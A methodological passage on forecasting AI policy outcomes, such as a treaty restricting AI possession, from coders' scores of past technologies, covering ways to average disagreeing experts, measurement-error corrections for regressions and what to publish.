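Suppose someone wants to know whether a treaty will limit which states may possess AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. The forecast uses only one attribute, ease of copying, and the five coders give AI the same invented scores as before. Rounded to whole numbers, the mean scores for past technologies are 1 (nuclear weapons), 2 (electricity), 3 (the printing press), 3 (genetic engineering) and 5 (encryption). Only nuclear weapons count as a past "yes".

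Each technology's weight is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between its score and AI's. The forecast is nuclear weapons' share of the total weight. If AI scores 2, electricity has the same score and a weight of 1. Nuclear weapons, the printing press and genetic engineering are one point away and weigh 0.37 each, and encryption is three points away and weighs 0.05. The forecast is therefore 0.37/2.15, or 17%.

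| Score used for AI | Forecast of a treaty |
|---|---|
| Coder A: 2 | 17% |
| Coder D: 3 | 5% |
| Coder C: 4 | 4% |
| Coders B and E: 5 | 1% |
| Mean of the five scores: 3.8 | 4% |
| Average of the five coders' forecasts | 6% |

The last two rows differ because the forecast doesn't change evenly with the score. Changing AI's score from 3 to 2 raises the forecast by 12 percentage points, while changing it from 3 to 5 lowers the forecast by only 4. Coder A's low score therefore has a large effect on the average forecast, whereas the higher scores offset it in the average score.

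Averaging the scores makes sense if the coders are estimating the same quantity and their errors are random, because the errors partly cancel. If they hold rival views and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be right, averaging the forecasts is better. But in this example the coders disagreed because the question was vague, which neither average would have shown. Given the full rubric entry, all five gave AI a 5, which would make the forecast about 1%.

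The forecaster should report the range from 1% to 17% alongside any average. Someone deciding whether to prepare for treaty negotiations might reasonably ignore a 4% chance but not a 17% one, so they should know that one expert's scores imply the higher figure.

These forecasts also use the same rounded means for the past technologies. Using each coder's own scores instead raises Coder D's forecast from 5% to 15%, because D gave nuclear weapons a 2 instead of a 1. The forecast changes this much even though the coders agreed closely about the past technologies, with an alpha of 0.88. The average of the five forecasts rises to 8%.

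Five cases and one attribute can't support a real forecast. Predicting the outcome for nuclear weapons from the other four technologies gives 0%, which is wrong for the only case where a treaty happened. The outcomes are also open to dispute. If an analyst counted Cold War export controls on encryption as a "yes", an AI score of 5 would give 76% instead of 1%.

### Other ways to average

The choice of average can matter even when the forecast changes linearly with the score. *When Experts Disagree* (Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin, 2018) shows this with expert ratings of European political parties. Experts placed France's National Front almost everywhere on an economic left–right scale, with most answers near 2–3 or 8–10. The mean score was centre-right, where few experts had placed the party.

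They also simulated panels of 5 to 20 experts, each judging 100 parties whose true positions were known. The mean was biased, partly because experts judging a party at the end of a scale can err only towards the middle, and adding experts didn't remove the bias. The median worked almost perfectly. When some of the simulated experts placed extreme parties on the opposite side of the scale, all the averages were biased, but the mean was the most biased.

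For AI, the median score of 4 gives a forecast of 4%, and the most common score of 5 gives 1%. The median is a sensible check against one careless coder. But the mirror-image simulation assumed the majority was right, and nobody knows whether that is true for AI. If only Coder A noticed something important, using the median discards it.

Lindstädt and colleagues also bootstrapped the expert ratings, drawing new panels at random from the existing answers. When they reanalysed a study of how voters notice parties' changes of policy, the main effect fell to 57% of its original size with bootstrapped medians and 41% with the most common answers, and neither effect was statistically significant. They don't claim that the original finding was wrong, because they allowed for error in only one of the study's two measures of parties' positions. Bootstrapping AI's five scores gives a median of 2 in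 about 6% of draws, 3 in 26%, 4 in 37% and 5 in 32%.

*Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* reports that, in simulations, the mean of the experts' scores did about as well as item response models when experts made small errors, but worse when they made large ones. An item response model may therefore be worth using for a table of contested scores, if the panel is big enough to fit one.

Forecasts can also be averaged in different ways. The five coders' forecasts have a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n forecasts) of 3.6% and an ordinary average of 6%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, uses a geometric mean to estimate a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs are very uncertain. A reader commenting on Bates's analysis distinguishes the claim that the risk varies greatly across possible worlds from the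 claim that the geometric mean is the right probability to believe.

The first claim doesn't establish the second. In the reader's summary, there is a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeds 35%. Those cases alone add at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it must be higher than 1.6%. Bates is right that the spread is more informative than any average. But a forecaster who has to give one probability, and considers the coders equally likely to be right, should use the ordinary average.

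### Disagreement and ignorance

A range across coders doesn't show how much evidence each of them had. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy research group, proposes separate figures for the evidence in favour of an outcome, the evidence against it, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. "Belief" is the figure for evidence in favour, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the figure for evidence against.

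Two coders could both put the chance of a treaty at 6% and mean quite different things:

| Coder's position | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject well | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Knows very little | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.90 | 0.6% | 90.6% |

Lohn derives a probability by dividing the evidence for a treaty by all the evidence, which gives 6% in both rows. The second coder would probably change the forecast after learning a little more, while the first wouldn't.

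Combining these figures is harder than collecting them. Lohn gives an example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the rest of each expert's answer represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If it represents evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results. The rules also assume that the experts have separate evidence, but coders who read the same fact sheet do not. It therefore seems better to collect the extra figures and publish them for each coder without combining them.

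### How errors in scores affect a regression

With enough past technologies, an analyst might use regression instead of distances. A regression estimates how much an outcome, such as years to widespread adoption, changes with each attribute's score. The estimated change per point is that attribute's coefficient.

Random error in a single attribute pulls its coefficient towards zero. On average, the estimated coefficient equals the true coefficient multiplied by the reliability of the scores, as measured by the ICC. If reliability is 0.6, the estimate averages 60% of the true effect.

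Averaging several coders' scores reduces this problem. For the five past technologies in the invented table, reliability is about 0.90 for one coder and 0.98 for the average of five. If scoring them as of an early date raised the variance between coders to 1.6, the reliability of the five-coder average would drop to about 0.85.

When a forecast uses several attributes, errors in their scores can bias an estimate towards zero or away from it. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* calls it a common misconception that such errors always push an estimate towards zero. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) show in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* how an error in one variable can create a false effect for another.

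Suppose the strictness of international controls depends on what a technology costs to develop, and not on how hard it is to copy. Costly technologies also tend to be hard to copy, with a correlation of 0.7. Everything is in standard deviations, the true effect of cost is 0.6, and only the cost scores contain errors:

| Reliability of the cost scores | Estimated effect of cost | Estimated effect of difficulty of copying |
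|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Cost left out | – | 0.42 |

Difficulty of copying has no effect, but at a reliability of 0.5 it seems to matter more than cost. Scoring more technologies would make the analyst more confident in this mistake.

Hindsight can also exaggerate an effect if coders score nuclear weapons as harder to copy because they know a treaty limited their spread. The error then depends on the outcome. Keogh and White (2014) call this differential error in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*. It can bias the estimate in either direction, and the simplest corrections don't account for it.

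### Correcting for the errors

Regression calibration is the simplest correction. For a single attribute, the analyst divides the coefficient by the reliability of the scores, so an estimate of 0.6 with a reliability of 0.6 becomes 1. This assumes that the scoring errors are random and unrelated to the outcome, and that the analyst knows how large they are. The analyst can estimate their size from disagreement between coders, but this misses any mistake that all the coders share.

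Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, makes the errors worse in order to learn what would happen without them. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, describe the steps:

1. Add random errors to the scores, with a variance half as large as that of the original errors, and estimate the coefficient. Repeat this 100 times and average the results.
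2. Do the same with added variances of 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original.
3. Fit a curve through the averages and extend it back to the point where there would be no error.

If the true coefficient is 1 and reliability is 0.6, the uncorrected estimate is 0.60, and the four amounts of added error lower it to about 0.50, 0.43, 0.38 and 0.33. A quadratic curve through these five values gives 0.85 at zero error, while a straight line gives only 0.71. SIMEX therefore works only if the analyst has chosen the right curve as well as the right error variance. The added errors could also produce scores outside the rating scale, such as a 6 when the maximum is 5.

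Multiple imputation creates several versions of the table, each with a plausible set of true scores, and runs the regression on each. With m versions, the variance of the final estimate is

average variance within versions + (1 + 1/m) × variance between versions.

If the average sampling variance is 0.04 and the estimates from ten versions of the scores have a variance of 0.02, the total variance is 0.04 + 1.1 × 0.02 = 0.062, so the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.25. A quick way to make the versions is to draw one coder's score at random for each technology. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of coder, but it doesn't correct the bias, because every score drawn still contains that coder's error. A full correction needs a model of how coders' scores relate to the true ones. If the analyst has information about errors that depend on the outcome, imputation can allow for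 them.

A joint Bayesian model has three parts, which it estimates together. The first describes how the outcome depends on true scores, the second how true scores vary between technologies, and the third how coders' scores relate to true scores. The item response model described earlier could serve as the third part. The joint model gives a range of plausible values for each true score and carries that uncertainty into the forecast. All three parts have to be roughly right, and with few technologies the analyst's starting assumptions strongly affect the results.

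Studies differ on which correction works best. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations, regression calibration was almost unbiased, while SIMEX had a median bias of −19%. In Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues' *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (2026), separate teams applied each method to simulated data without knowing the true relationships, most of which were curved. In the first stage, SIMEX came closest to the truth, followed by multiple imputation. Regression calibration and the Bayesian methods did worse on average than no correction, partly because a correction reduces bias but makes estimates more variable. The full results, in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026), contradicted the researchers' expectation that Bayesian methods and multiple imputation would do best.

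Those first-stage datasets had 15,000 people each, and the smallest in Nab and Groenwold's study had 125. An analyst with twenty technologies should treat any correction as a test of how much the conclusion could change. If regression calibration and SIMEX give very different answers, the table probably can't support a regression.

None of these corrections settles the dispute about AI's own score. AI isn't in the regression, because its outcome is still unknown, so the analyst uses its score only afterwards, when applying the formula to AI. A Bayesian model can pull a disputed score towards the average of past technologies, but only by assuming that AI comes from the same population. That assumption is hard to justify when the forecaster is asking whether AI has any precedent. Applying the formula to each coder's score is usually clearer.

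### Whether to keep a contested attribute

A low alpha doesn't show whether a disagreement matters to the forecast. The analyst can find out by running the forecast with each coder's scores in turn:

| What the analyst finds | What to do with the attribute |
|---|---|
| Every coder's scores give nearly the same forecast | Keep it and report the low agreement |
| A clearer question brings the scores together | Rewrite it and rescore every technology |
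| A dispute remains and changes the forecast | Keep it and report a forecast for each view |
| Most coders can't score most technologies, or nobody can explain how it affects the outcome | Drop it |

Lindstädt and colleagues advise that using badly measured items at all may be unwise. This is reasonable when the scores are mostly noise, but a strict cut-off can leave nothing to analyse. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports how much experts agreed on six attributes of business ideas. Krippendorff's alpha for market size was 0.48 among ideas in language technology and 0.08 among those in materials. No attribute reached Krippendorff's usual threshold of 0.667 in either field, so applying it would have eliminated all six. The experts also differed in how strictly they scored, which suggests checking how they used the scale before discarding anything.

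Dropping every contested attribute would also make the forecast look more certain than it is. In the previous section, the coders disagreed about ease of copying but all gave AI a 4 for development costs. If the analyst uses only development costs, every coder's scores give a 19% chance of a treaty. With both attributes, the forecasts range from 6% to 15%. The 19% forecast is higher than all of these because it leaves out the possibility that AI is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon.

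The same problem affects a regression. In the example of international controls, difficulty of copying had a false effect of 0.42 when the analyst left out cost, and 0.28 when the analyst included cost scores with a reliability of only 0.5. Zoh and colleagues show that in this simple case, where only one variable contains errors, the false effect always shrinks as reliability improves. Including an unreliable attribute can therefore be better than leaving it out. With many attributes and few technologies, though, each extra attribute makes the estimates less stable.

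The designer should write down these rules before seeing AI's scores. Experts are likely to disagree most about the attributes on which AI seems new, so dropping contested rows afterwards could easily make AI look ordinary.

### When to give history less weight

A forecaster can combine the historical forecast, H, with an estimate from other evidence, E:

forecast = w × H + (1 − w) × E.

The weight, w, reflects how much the forecaster trusts the historical comparison. If the historical estimate, H, is 6% and arms control specialists put the chance of a treaty at 30%, a weight of 0.8 gives a forecast of 11% and a weight of 0.4 gives 20%.

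People have long disagreed about how similar past cases must be to be useful in a forecast. In an exchange quoted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), Yudkowsky argued that no past situation was similar enough to AI to predict when it would arrive. Hanson replied that less similar cases can still be useful, and suggested looking at earlier cases in which someone predicted an event and claimed it was unlike anything before. *The Outside View's Domain*, written as a dialogue, objects that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's evidence for relying on past cases came from cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, and may not extend to processes that work differently.

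Both arguments have some force, but the answer should depend on the outcome in question. There are three good reasons to lower w:

- AI is unusually isolated from past technologies on the attributes that matter for this outcome, by the tests in the previous section.
- Whatever produced the outcome in the past, such as inspections of nuclear material, may not work for AI.
- The method predicts past technologies badly when the analyst leaves each one out in turn.

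Disagreement about AI's scores is a reason to report a wider range, and perhaps to rely less on similarity by weighting the past technologies more equally. In the worked example, equal weights would give the base rate of one in five. That forecast would still rely entirely on history, but it wouldn't require knowing which technologies AI resembles.

Lowering w shifts weight from the historical comparison to another basis for the forecast, so the forecaster should also ask how reliable that alternative is. One expert's theory of how states will respond to AI, for example, may have a worse record than a rough historical comparison.

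### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to repeat the forecast with different choices. The report should include:

- the full rubric, the description of each technology, the date for each column, and any changes made after the pilot
- every coder's independent scores, under a code name if necessary, with reasons, abstentions and any later revisions
- agreement for each attribute, with a confidence interval, and the spread of scores for each technology on each attribute
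- the outcome recorded for each past technology and the evidence for it
- the forecast from each coder's scores, as well as from the mean and median
- the rules for dropping attributes, the forecast with and without each contested one, and the reasons for the weight given to history.

The *APPENDIX* (2018) to *When Experts Disagree* describes agreement as the extent to which raters are interchangeable. Publishing a separate forecast from each rater's scores tests this directly, because interchangeable raters would produce much the same forecast.

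Admitting that the scores are subjective isn't a substitute for reporting these results, because readers still can't tell whether scoring errors might change a forecast from 4% to 5% or from 1% to 17%. Zoh and colleagues make the same criticism of nutrition researchers who mention measurement error as a limitation but don't adjust their analysis for it.

The analyst can also use a safeguard from Thiébaut and colleagues, whose teams wrote their code without knowing the right answers. Someone else could hold back AI's scores while the analyst chooses the distance formula, the type of average and any correction for error, and tests them on the past technologies. The analyst would then publish the code and run it unchanged with AI's scores added. The analyst should report any later analysis separately and explain why it was added.
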